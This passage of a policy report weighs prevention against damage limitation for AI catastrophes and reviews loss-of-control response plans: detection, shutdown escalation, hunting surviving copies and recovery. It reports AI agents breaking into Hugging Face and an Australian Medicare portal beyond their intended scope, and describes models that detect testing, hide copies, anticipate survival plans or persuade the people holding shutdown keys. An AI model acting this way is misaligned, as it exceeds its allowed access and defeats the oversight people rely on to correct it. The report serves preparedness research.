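But this kind of agreement doesn't cover the risk the forecasters disagree about. In the extreme case, the disaster is extinction and nothing can reduce its severity, so s is zero. Both forecasters still accept the $20 million measure because its $25 million co-benefit gives it a net benefit of $5 million, but it leaves the worried forecaster's expected loss at $2,000 million.

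A mixed case is more realistic. Both forecasters might see a 0.1% chance of a recoverable disaster, while the worried one also sees a 19.9% chance of extinction. A measure that halves the damage from recoverable disasters is worth $5 million to each of them. It removes half of the sceptic's expected loss but only 0.25% of the worried forecaster's. The measure's value is the same under both forecasts only because it does nothing about the extra danger that the worried forecaster sees.

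### Costs that arise only after a disaster

One advantage of damage limitation is that some of its costs arise only if the disaster happens. If carrying out a plan during the disaster would cost K, its net benefit is p × (s × L − K), and p doesn't affect whether this is positive or negative. If shutting down the AI systems used by a country's banks would cost $600 million and prevent $1,000 million of damage during a disaster, both forecasters should want the banks to do it. The plan is worth $0.4 million to the sceptic and $80 million to the worried forecaster. If the shutdown would cost $1,200 million, both should reject it.

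Prevention can't have quite this structure, because people have to bear its burden before anyone knows whether the disaster would have happened. The nearest equivalent is a restriction that waits for a warning sign, such as a pause that begins only if tests find a dangerous ability. It imposes little burden unless the sign appears, but then people still have to decide how likely a disaster has become, and they may disagree as much as before.

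The advantage shrinks if preparation costs money. If the banks have to spend F in advance on staff and drills, there is again a threshold, equal to F / (s × L − K). It is 0.25% if F is $1 million, which is too high for the sceptic to support the plan, but 0.05% if F is $200,000, which is low enough. False alarms also reduce the advantage. A 0.1% chance that officials order the shutdown by mistake has an expected cost of $0.6 million, which is more than the plan's expected saving under the sceptic's forecast.

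Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, describe a case where the timing of costs makes a large difference. Smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and the money would be spent even if no war came. Instead, they propose researching and planning "resilient foods" that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They expect the preparation to cost tens of millions of dollars, and most of the cost of producing the food would come only after a catastrophe.

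### The chain from accident to extinction

The previous section described the three layers of protection in the model by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. As a formula, it is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it kills everyone if it becomes global.

The formula can help locate a disagreement. The sceptic might put c at 20%, g at 5% and e at 10%, which gives 0.1%. The worried forecaster might put them at 50%, 50% and 80%, which gives 20%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 on whether a catastrophe will start, 10 on whether it would become global and 8 on whether it would then kill everyone, so most of their 200-fold disagreement is about how well society would cope.

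The next table shows what each forecaster would gain if a measure lowered one of the three chances by one percentage point, with extinction again valued at $10,000 million.

| Chance lowered by one point | Value to the sceptic | Value to the worried forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe starts (c) | $0.5 million | $40 million | 80 |
| It becomes global (g) | $2 million | $40 million | 20 |
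| It kills everyone (e) | $1 million | $25 million | 25 |

The two forecasters disagree most about g, but they come closest to agreeing on the value of lowering it. Lowering g by one point is worth 0.01 × c × e × L, which doesn't depend on g itself. The value of limiting damage is therefore less sensitive to the forecast in this example. If the forecasters disagreed mainly about c, whether anyone will build a dangerous AI system, the value of prevention would be less sensitive instead.

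This works only if both forecasters think the measure lowers the chance g by the same number of percentage points. One point is a fifth of the sceptic's 5% but a fiftieth of the worried forecaster's 50%. If they instead thought the measure cut g by the same fraction, its value would again differ 200-fold between them.

The forecasters may also disagree about whether a measure would work at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI that deliberately kills everyone as an "agency risk". Such an attacker may get through the last layer more easily because it can anticipate survival plans. Someone with this danger in mind might think that shelters and food stores don't lower e at all.

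Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also acknowledge that their model ignores interactions between layers. Traffic restrictions in a pandemic, for example, might slow the disease but also slow research on a treatment.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

The layered model leaves out outcomes that involve no sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include these in a formula that separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of avoiding permanent harm afterwards:

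P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q) + P(E without a catastrophe)

E is an existential outcome, meaning human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. p_cat is the chance of a catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three existential outcomes if a catastrophe happens. Survival alone doesn't count as success, because the survivors could still have permanently lost influence over the future.

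If p_cat is 20%, Q is 90% and the last term is 1%, the total risk is 2% + 1% = 3%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe lowers the total to 2%. So does raising Q to 95%, which halves the chance of failing to recover.

Neither change affects the last 1%, which covers cases such as people gradually handing decisions to AI until they can't take them back. A government that prepares only for sudden disasters would miss this. Keeping enough trained staff to run essential services without AI might prevent it, and would also help after a sudden failure.

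The formula is an accounting identity, true whatever the numbers are, so it can't show how large any of them is or whether a particular measure would change them. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging policies by Q alone. In the example, the 20% chance of a catastrophe is made up of 18 points that are recoverable and 2 that are not. Better software security might prevent half of the recoverable catastrophes and a quarter of the unrecoverable ones, leaving 9 points and 1.5 points. Q would fall from 90% to about 86%, which would make the policy look harmful even though it reduced the risk of an existential outcome.

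### Attitudes to risk

The analysis so far counts a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 as no worse than losing $10 for certain. Most people don't see the two as equal, and their attitudes to risk affect the value of prevention and damage limitation differently.

People who are more averse to risk always want more damage limitation, other things being equal, because it works like insurance. But they may want either more or less prevention, as the economists Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985. A householder who buys better locks and is burgled anyway loses both the jewellery and the price of the locks, and so ends up worse off than one who was burgled without buying them. A more risk-averse householder may therefore spend less on locks, depending on how likely a burglary is and on the details of their preferences.

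This gives people with the same forecast a reason to prefer limiting damage. A rule for judging risk narrows the gap between people with different forecasts only if it makes the probability itself matter less, and one of the rules Chong studies does this.

Chong considers a decision-maker who wants to keep down the average loss in the worst cases, a measure called Tail Value-at-Risk. If these are the worst 1% of cases, the sceptic expects the disaster in a tenth of them, for an average loss of $1,000 million. The worried forecaster expects it in all of them, for an average loss of $10,000 million. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10 instead of 200.

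Under this rule, cutting severity by 10% is worth $100 million to the sceptic and $1,000 million to the worried forecaster, so both would pay $20 million for it. Cutting the probability by 10% is also worth $100 million to the sceptic, but it is worth nothing to the worried forecaster, because the disaster would still have an 18% chance and fill the whole of the worst 1%. Damage limitation therefore gets wider support than a preventive measure with the same cost, as the strong version of the claim requires.

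This is a strange reason for agreement, however, because a government that followed this rule would see no gain in lowering the chance of a disaster from 20% to 2%. The result also doesn't hold for extinction if nothing can make extinction less severe.

The forecast matters even more under a related rule, Value-at-Risk. At a 99% confidence level, Value-at-Risk is the smallest figure that losses have no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. For the sceptic, who puts the chance of disaster at only 0.1%, this figure is zero, so spending anything to prevent or limit the disaster seems pointless. For the worried forecaster, it is the full $10,000 million. Chong shows that the best plan under this rule never needs both kinds of measure. The decision-maker does nothing, lowers the probability just enough to reach the threshold, or only limits the damage.

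Under Tail Value-at-Risk, it can make sense to invest in both prevention and recovery. Chong finds that whether they are substitutes or complements depends partly on their costs. If the two compete for the same IT staff, doing more of one makes the other more expensive, and they tend to be substitutes. If a single upgrade provides information that both need, they can be complements. But the further into the worst cases the decision-maker looks, the more likely they are to be substitutes. So a government that cares only about the most extreme outcomes would have less reason to increase both together.

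### When nobody knows the probability

Experts disagree about AI risk partly because nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*. Many people would prefer a lottery with a known 50% chance of winning to one where the chance is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, even though the average chance is the same. This is *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, in addition to any dislike of risk.

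If a government thought the sceptic and the worried forecaster were equally likely to be right, its average forecast would be about 10%. Under the standard theory, it should act as though it knew the chance was 10%. An ambiguity-averse government would act as though the chance was higher.

*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) found that the extra pessimism of people who dislike uncertain odds increases spending on limiting damage but can reduce spending on prevention.

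For example, suppose a householder has $100,000, might lose $75,000 of it, and thinks the chance of the loss is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which averages 10%. Because the householder is averse to ambiguity, they act as though the chance were 15%. Suppose also that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them after the loss as without it.

At a 10% chance of loss, the householder would give up about 18 cents now for each extra dollar after a loss. If the householder acts as though the chance is 15%, this rises to 26 cents, because the extra dollar seems more likely to be needed. So ambiguity aversion increases demand for damage limitation.

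Now suppose the householder can pay to lower the probability of the loss by one percentage point. The benefit is the same at any starting probability, as it was for the theft of AI models. But the householder pays whether or not the loss happens, and would miss the money more if it did. Because the householder acts as though the loss is more likely, the most they would pay falls from about $910 to about $870.

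The fall is small and depends on fairly strict conditions. All the ambiguity has to be about the chance of the bad outcome, people have to become less averse to risk as they get richer, and prevention has to leave the ambiguity as large as before. Lowering both of the householder's possible probabilities by half a point, to 0.5% and 18.5%, meets the last condition because they stay 18 points apart. Halving them, to 0.5% and 9.5%, narrows the gap to nine points. As Alary and colleagues note, the economist Arthur Snow studied proportional cuts like this one and found that ambiguity aversion increases prevention.

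The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people pay. In the model Alary and colleagues use, the cost and the possible loss come in the same period. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2015) studies people who pay first and find out later whether the loss happens. Ambiguity aversion then increases spending on both insurance and prevention, provided that the effort doesn't add to the ambiguity and that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. Because people pay out of today's money, paying no longer hurts more when the loss is likely. This model is probably closer to AI policy, where governments pay for research and backups years before they might need them.

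Extinction may even reverse the first result. Money spent on prevention hurts the householder more after a loss, because the householder is then poorer, but after extinction nobody is left to miss the money. The more likely a government thinks extinction is, the less of a sacrifice spending on prevention seems, so by the logic of the model an ambiguity-averse government should spend more on prevention. Alary and colleagues don't consider this case, but it is the one the most worried forecasters care about.

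Ambiguity about AI is therefore a weak reason to prefer limiting damage. It is strongest when a disaster is survivable, prevention lowers every plausible probability of disaster by the same number of percentage points, and people pay at about the time they would suffer the loss.

### Emergency food compared with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much a dollar would improve humanity's long-term prospects if spent on limiting damage or on prevention. For limiting damage, they considered spending about $100 million on resilient foods. For prevention, they considered giving AI safety research more money on top of the $3 billion they expected it to receive.

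For food, they multiplied the chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia by the share of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, and then by the share of that loss the preparations would avoid. They made a similar calculation for smaller disasters that would cut the world's food production by about 10%. They ran the calculation in two versions, one based partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes and the other on the judgement of Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors.

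| Average estimate | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss avoided by spending on resilient foods | 30% | 20% |
| Long-term potential lost in a 10% food shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |

For AI, they assumed that doubling safety work would avert about 3% of the bad outcomes and that about 500 researchers would be doing that work. They also allowed for new researchers attracting others to the field. With their average inputs, one more researcher would cost $6 million over a career and avert about 0.02% of the bad outcomes.

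In both versions, the next dollar spent on food looked 100 to 400 times as valuable as a dollar spent on AI safety, and the estimated chance that food was the better use of money was 98% to 99%. By the hundred-millionth dollar, food looked three to six times as valuable, and the chance had fallen to between 84% and 93%.

These percentages cover only the uncertainty inside the models, and Denkenberger and colleagues say the uncertainty outside them is very large. Only 8 of the 32 researchers they contacted replied to their survey. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with the organisation that ran the survey, which promotes resilient foods. The food and AI calculations are also independent of each other, although a nuclear war might stop anyone from building advanced AI.

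The comparison is weak evidence about whether limiting damage is better than prevention in general, because the two projects address different disasters. It also depends on the assumption that each further dollar achieves less than the last. This strongly favoured resilient foods, which had received less than $1 million, because the paper valued a dollar for AI safety as if it came after an expected $3 billion. A neglected way of preventing nuclear war might have done well for the same reason.

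The calculation shows that the value of damage limitation can depend heavily on a forecast. In Sandberg's version, the value of resilient foods was more sensitive to the yearly chance of nuclear war than to any other input. In the survey version, the plausible range for that chance ran from 0.006% to 2%, a factor of more than 300. Denkenberger and colleagues could reverse the result by setting three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, including the chance of nuclear war in both cases. They did not test the AI inputs in the same way.

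Outside reviewers liked the paper but had doubts about acting on it. David Reinstein (2023) published extracts from three reviews in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*. Alex Bates, who analyses cost-effectiveness, thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this paper alone, and wanted evidence that companies wouldn't develop the foods anyway. Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, pointed out that the paper had not tested whether a differently structured model would give the same answer.

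The co-benefits are a better argument for resilient foods than the comparison with AI safety. Extreme weather on several continents at once or a large volcanic eruption could cut harvests by about 10%, and the poorest people would suffer most. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that preparing for such shortfalls would save lives at an expected cost of $0.20 to $400 each. The two versions of their model give estimates that differ more than 400-fold for how much a 10% shortfall would damage humanity's long-term prospects. A donor who wants to stop people from starving doesn't need to settle that question or have a view on AI.

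## Can an AI system that escapes control be contained, and can society recover?

Preparing for an AI failure is worth the money only if people can regain control afterwards, or at least stop the harm from growing. Emergency planners call the most serious cases *loss of control*, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, bases a response plan on the last part of that definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering. If it would be impossible, no such plan can help, and the only useful work is to change conditions beforehand so that control could be regained in more situations. Losing control permanently need not mean extinction, since people might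 survive but never again have much say over their future.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, instead divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. They leave out the gradual loss of human influence because it is so uncertain, so their scheme has no clear place for a future in which people survive without control.

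The Medicare breach of June 2026 would be a deviation. It wouldn't count as loss of control under the definition Gruetzemacher uses, because nobody had to make extreme sacrifices to regain control. But it probably would count under a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes AI systems that operate beyond the scope their operators intended. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition, people will "cry wolf" over minor incidents and the public will come to dismiss serious ones.

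### Detection

AI developers are usually in the best position to notice that a system is misbehaving. Gruetzemacher thinks that, unless governments regulate much more heavily, developers are probably the only people who can stop a hostile system before it spreads beyond one data centre. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers watch for misbehaviour and whom they tell when they find it.

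There were delays at both points in the Medicare breach. The table breaks them down, using the timeline Information Age compiled from documents presented to the Australian parliament.

| What had to happen | Who had to do it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Find the breach | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
| Tell the portal's owner | OpenAI | At least 29 more days |
| Read the email | Services Australia | Almost 36 hours |
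| Confirm the flaw | Services Australia | About four more days |
| Tell the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies | The Australian government | Nine days after the email |

Better monitoring would have fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the incident for more than a third of the 83 days before the company's email. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to a public inbox, so Services Australia handled it much like any other software flaw report. The officials who would have to coordinate a national response to a dangerous AI system were among the last to hear about the incident.

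OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it should have handled its response better and offering to help Australia work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Its account of how it learned of the breach begins with the Hugging Face incident, so without that incident it might have taken even longer to find the breach. Prime Minister Albanese said that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

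Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI said publicly that its models had done it. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity, going back to late May, when one of its teams saw an agent posting on a message board that the agents were using to cooperate. A victim can notice an attack without knowing its source, and the developer may not be looking at the records that would identify it, so victims and developers need a quick way to reach each other.

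In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detecting these incidents relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Detection is even harder for open-weight models, because people can modify them and run them unmonitored. Researchers have also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because some can tell when they are being tested.

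### Verification

After an alarm, someone has to find out whether it is real and how serious it is. That takes technical staff who can examine the affected system, a developer willing to share its records, and an official with the authority to act on the findings.

Services Australia began repairing its portal before it had confirmed the flaw. That was sensible because strengthening a website does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas shutting down a country's networks would do a lot of harm.

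Suppose a real incident happens on one day in a thousand, and a monitoring system catches 99% of real incidents but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days (these numbers, and any others in this section without a source, are invented). Over a thousand days there will be about ten false alarms and one real one, so each alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If shutting down the networks would cost $40 billion and, in a real incident, would avert $250 billion of damage, officials should order the shutdown only when the chance that the alarm is real is above 40/250, or 16%. At 9%, they need more evidence first, perhaps within minutes.

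In practice, officials don't have even a rough figure like the 16%. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a problem. People would have to argue during the incident about what counts as enough evidence.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and suggests that the response should work even if they go badly. That can't be true of the most drastic measures, though it may be true of milder ones, because Gruetzemacher thinks the most drastic measures require "extremely high-confidence verification" and concedes that officials may be unable to get it quickly.

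### Containment

Gruetzemacher would contain an incident by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI system needs to keep operating on a large scale. The method depends on whether the incident is accidental or adversarial.

In an accidental incident, no AI system is trying to escape control. For example, many trading or logistics systems might react to each other faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such incidents. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Circuit-breakers work without anyone having to decide in the moment, and operators can reset them quickly. If a circuit-breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect.

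In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control and adapts to what people do. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps, an idea from nuclear strategy. Officials would first isolate the system, then move to harsher measures if that fails, with each step authorised by more senior people than the last. Unlike a circuit-breaker, each measure would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

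Three severity classes apply to both kinds of incident.

| Class | What it affects | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, limits on speed, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Networks, groups of data centres, robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, an international response |
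| 2 | Essential infrastructure over a wide area | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Cutting power and stopping production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A government should move up a class only when the incident threatens to do more damage than the response would. The threshold for Class 2 is very high because cutting power over a wide area could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve that step for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether. An automatic trigger is generally unsuitable because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

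The jump from Class 0 to Class 1 may come suddenly. An incident too large for one data centre to contain will probably involve systems running in many places, so officials may never face a manageable case involving only two or three. Some of the machines may also be in homes, or in countries that refuse to help. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no single country could manage a widely distributed incident unless other countries cooperated or it violated their sovereignty, and that the framework doesn't deal with this.

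Circuit-breakers are also poorly suited to one of the accidental cases Gruetzemacher includes, the slow loss of control that happens when people depend on AI for years and forget how to manage without it. There may be no sudden change to trip the breaker, and by the time anyone wants to use it, switching the AI off could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

### When switching off one system is not enough

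An off switch can work when a model runs on known machines, because its operator can disconnect it. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater danger. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to.

Suppose an AI system forecasts how much medicine a country's pharmacies will need, and its forecasts go badly wrong. Suppliers' software has already placed orders based on them, factories have changed what they make, and warehouse managers have moved stock. Switching off the system prevents new errors but doesn't undo any of this. If the pharmacies no longer have staff who can estimate demand, switching it off also creates a new shortage.

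The health ministry in this example can legally and physically stop the system, but it may hesitate because it has no replacement. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat control as a property of the people, software and institutions together. Control depends on whether people can see what is happening, find the source, act with real authority and keep essential services running in the meantime.

An independently built backup forecasting system would let the ministry shut down the faulty one, but a second copy of the same model would probably make the same errors and give operators another system to switch off. Keeping a few people who can do the work by hand may be more useful than either backup, provided they practise.

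This argument holds even if the AI is neither hostile nor especially capable, so it applies to systems that companies and governments could deploy now and is relevant even to people who think superintelligence is a fantasy. Such a process may still be controllable. A government that had mapped which services depended on the forecaster and agreed on a replacement in advance could turn it off fairly safely.

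### Removing the threat

Copies of an AI system can survive containment, and if officials then reconnect the networks, the incident can start again. Gruetzemacher therefore wants the threat removed before anyone lifts the containment measures. Security agencies, data-centre operators and perhaps the owners of ordinary computers would have to help remove it, and they would need to know which machines the system could have reached.

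After an accidental incident, removal may be as simple as disabling the link that let several AI systems trigger each other. Operators could then restart everything in a "safe mode" with limited functions while they ran checks. After an adversarial incident, the AI might be hiding from operators, and they could never be entirely sure they had found every copy.

Michael Vermeer of RAND has suggested building an AI system to hunt the rogue one. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so it could be dangerous too. The surest method is to replace the affected networks and computers or leave them disconnected indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

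The search for surviving copies could easily become the most expensive part of the response. If a network shutdown costs $2 billion a day, keeping the network down for a month-long search costs $60 billion, and the pressure to reconnect keeps growing. Officials will probably have to decide how much doubt about surviving copies is acceptable before they reconnect, and no plan yet sets a standard for that.

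### Recovery

Utilities, hospitals, transport companies and local governments would do most of the recovery work. They would need spare equipment, people who can run services without the AI, and a way to communicate that doesn't rely on the failed networks.

Even a Class 0 incident can leave a lot to repair, because a developer might shut down a rogue agent within one data centre only after it has released malicious software. In a Class 1 or Class 2 incident, society also has to recover from the response. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, because modern supply chains depend on it.

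Problems in one service can also slow repairs in another. If the phone network fails, engineers can't coordinate repairs to the power grid, and without power the phone network stays down. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society may still have the equipment and expertise it needs but be unable to get them to the right places. So a government that stores generators also needs to decide who gets them and how to reach those people when the phones are down.

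A successful recovery takes more than speed. A small group might restore electricity within a week but keep its emergency powers permanently, or the country might reconnect everything as it was and suffer the same failure a year later. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether people can still govern themselves and choose a different approach next time.

### Resilience to the AI and to the shutdown

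Gruetzemacher wants governments to build two kinds of resilience before an incident. One is meant to keep containment possible however capable an AI system becomes, and the other to help people survive the containment measures.

Engineers would keep containment possible by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence couldn't get around. Robots might have a hardware check that stops them working unless a facility under human control regularly renews their cryptographic permission. Power stations might have a manual shutdown that no computer could override, and restarting them might require two authorised people to be physically present. The aim is to make containment possible, though extremely costly, in situations where it would otherwise be impossible. Gruetzemacher presents these measures as resilience, but they count as prevention if the event to be avoided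 is a permanent loss of control.

This approach is promising for particular dangers, but nobody can be confident it would cover them all. Gruetzemacher calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, but a hostile superintelligence would need to find only one condition the list had missed. It could also try to persuade the people who hold the keys. Gruetzemacher recognises this danger and hopes at least to leave the AI only methods that might fail.

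To survive containment, society would need supplies of food and medicine, backup power and plans for keeping government running. These preparations save lives in a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one. In the earlier example, officials needed a 16% chance that the alarm was real to justify a shutdown. If preparation halves the cost of a shutdown to $20 billion, they need only an 8% chance, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being real is now enough.

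But acting on weaker evidence means acting on more false alarms. Over a thousand days, the country would shut down its networks about eleven times, ten of them by mistake. The shutdowns would cost about $220 billion in total and avert about $250 billion of damage. That calculated gain is small, and the public would probably stop cooperating long before the real incident. More accurate monitoring might do more good than cheaper shutdowns.

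Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter hostile AI, because a system considering a takeover would be less sure of success and would find the threat of a shutdown more credible. This is speculative. Deterrence works only on an AI that weighs its chances as a cautious person would. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

### The RAND and Apollo plans

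Somani and colleagues focus mainly on getting warnings to people who can act on them. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would write and rehearse escalation procedures, while governments would protect employees who raise concerns and consider making incident reports mandatory. They also recommend fast, flexible containment measures, since containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

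Stix and colleagues put more weight on limiting what an AI system can do in the first place. They suggest examining where people will use the system, what tools and resources it can access, and what it is allowed to do with them. A hospital might let an agent read the staff timetable, require a person to approve any changes, and give the agent no connection to the medicine pumps.

They expect competition to push companies and governments to give AI more access anyway. Eventually society would reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. People would then have to contain the danger indefinitely, through testing, monitoring, limits on AI systems and emergency plans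 that are easy to carry out.

The Apollo and RAND plans would have helped at different points in the Medicare breach. Under the Apollo plan, someone at OpenAI would have asked what an agent researching medical spending needed to be able to do on other people's servers. Under the RAND plan, the security team would have had a procedure for warning Australia in August. Gruetzemacher's framework would have added little, because the incident was over long before anyone could contain it. But it goes further than the Apollo plan in matching shutdowns to the severity of an incident, which a government would need if a system were still spreading.

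Most of the Apollo plan is about prevention, and so are parts of the RAND plan, including its call for alignment research and better security for model weights. Someone can therefore support "loss-of-control planning" without supporting damage limitation.

### Whether these measures are politically tractable

Gruetzemacher calls resilience, unlike a pause in AI development, "politically tractable and immediately actionable". That description is plausible for automatic cut-offs inside data centres, which resemble safety devices that other industries already use. It is much less plausible for the rest of the plan. Gruetzemacher describes preparations for escalation as "politically expensive" and says they need authorisation at the national security level.

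A Class 2 shutdown would also meet at least two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria for extraordinary measures. It would do enormous harm to people who had done nothing wrong, and a government would probably have to order it under emergency powers. Someone who opposes a pause as an abuse of state power is unlikely to be comfortable with a standing plan to cut off the electricity. The plan might be easier to accept because a government would hope never to use it, but it works as a deterrent only if people believe the government would use it.

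There has been little progress even on the uncontroversial parts. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe but that no state has acted on their findings. It is also unclear which organisation could manage the search for every situation in which recovery would be impossible. If these measures were as tractable as Gruetzemacher suggests, some government would probably have started on them.

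*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Over three rounds, 24 US experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures and expressed limited optimism that they were feasible. The study tests Gruetzemacher's claim only indirectly, because it looked for ways to make a catastrophe less likely and the experts answered in early 2025, before the incidents at Medicare and Hugging Face. But much of Gruetzemacher's plan would also need new laws, such as rules for robot manufacturers and power companies.

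A more promising political argument is that resilience pays for itself. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a routine consequence of using AI. In a survey of companies using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

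The country that adopts AI first may therefore not gain the most from it. Suppose AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits but accidents cost it $40 billion a year, for a net gain of $60 billion. A rival starts a year later but manages the risks better and loses only $20 billion a year, for a net gain of $80 billion. Four years after the first country started, each has gained $240 billion, and from then on the rival is ahead.

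This argument should appeal to people who think extinction from AI is far-fetched, and to politicians who worry mainly about falling behind other countries. It supports backups, trained staff and circuit-breakers, which would help in ordinary accidents. It barely justifies a plan for cutting a nation's power, because the accidents Jackson has in mind are much less severe than a national catastrophe.

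Governments can at least put AI emergencies into their official plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Listing them costs little, but a government still has to pay for the equipment and staff to respond to them.

### Which failures are recoverable

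People can probably recover from an incident confined to one developer or data centre, and from most accidental failures in services that staff can still run by hand. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins are consistent with this, since both did limited immediate harm. But OpenAI's agents were pursuing narrow tasks and weren't trying to take permanent control of anything, so those cases are weak evidence about a system that does try. People who believe there will be no second chance to contain such a system think lessons from weaker ones could be misleading.

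Recovery is much less certain if a hostile system has spread across several countries, or if an essential service can no longer run without AI. A government might still regain control, but possibly only through a shutdown that did as much harm as the incident. Neither extinction nor a permanent loss of human influence can be reversed, though the latter would be hard to recognise at the time. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a failure to recover for some years doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, so anyone who calls a situation irreversible needs to explain what rules out every means of recovery.

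Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "robot insurgency" scenario, each with a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council's most senior members. Such an exercise can show how people in those roles make decisions, but not whether the measures they choose would work. To test that, a government could switch off the AI in a port or a tax office for a day, without warning the staff, and record which functions stopped. It could plant a harmless program on its networks and see how many copies its security teams found. It could also send a realistic warning to a public inbox and measure how long the warning took to reach a minister.

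Incident data would be more useful if developers published it in a standard form, including who first noticed each incident, how long detection took, how many false alarms came before it and when the victim learned of it. The delays in the Medicare case provide a baseline. If the delays in similar incidents in 2027 lasted only hours, containment would look much more realistic. No drill can safely test a widespread power cut, so estimates of the effects of a Class 2 shutdown must come from models and past blackouts.

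## Will defenders have enough time? Evidence from cyberattacks and biological weapons

The damage from AI misuse depends largely on whether defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders have to find their weak points, repair them and get the repairs to everyone who needs them. People who put damage limitation first and people who put prevention first can agree that this timing matters, though they disagree about whether defenders are likely to finish in time.

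Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Derek Thompson they acknowledge that slow change doesn't protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and staff training before it can use the same model. Slow adoption could therefore increase the danger by delaying defenders more than attackers.

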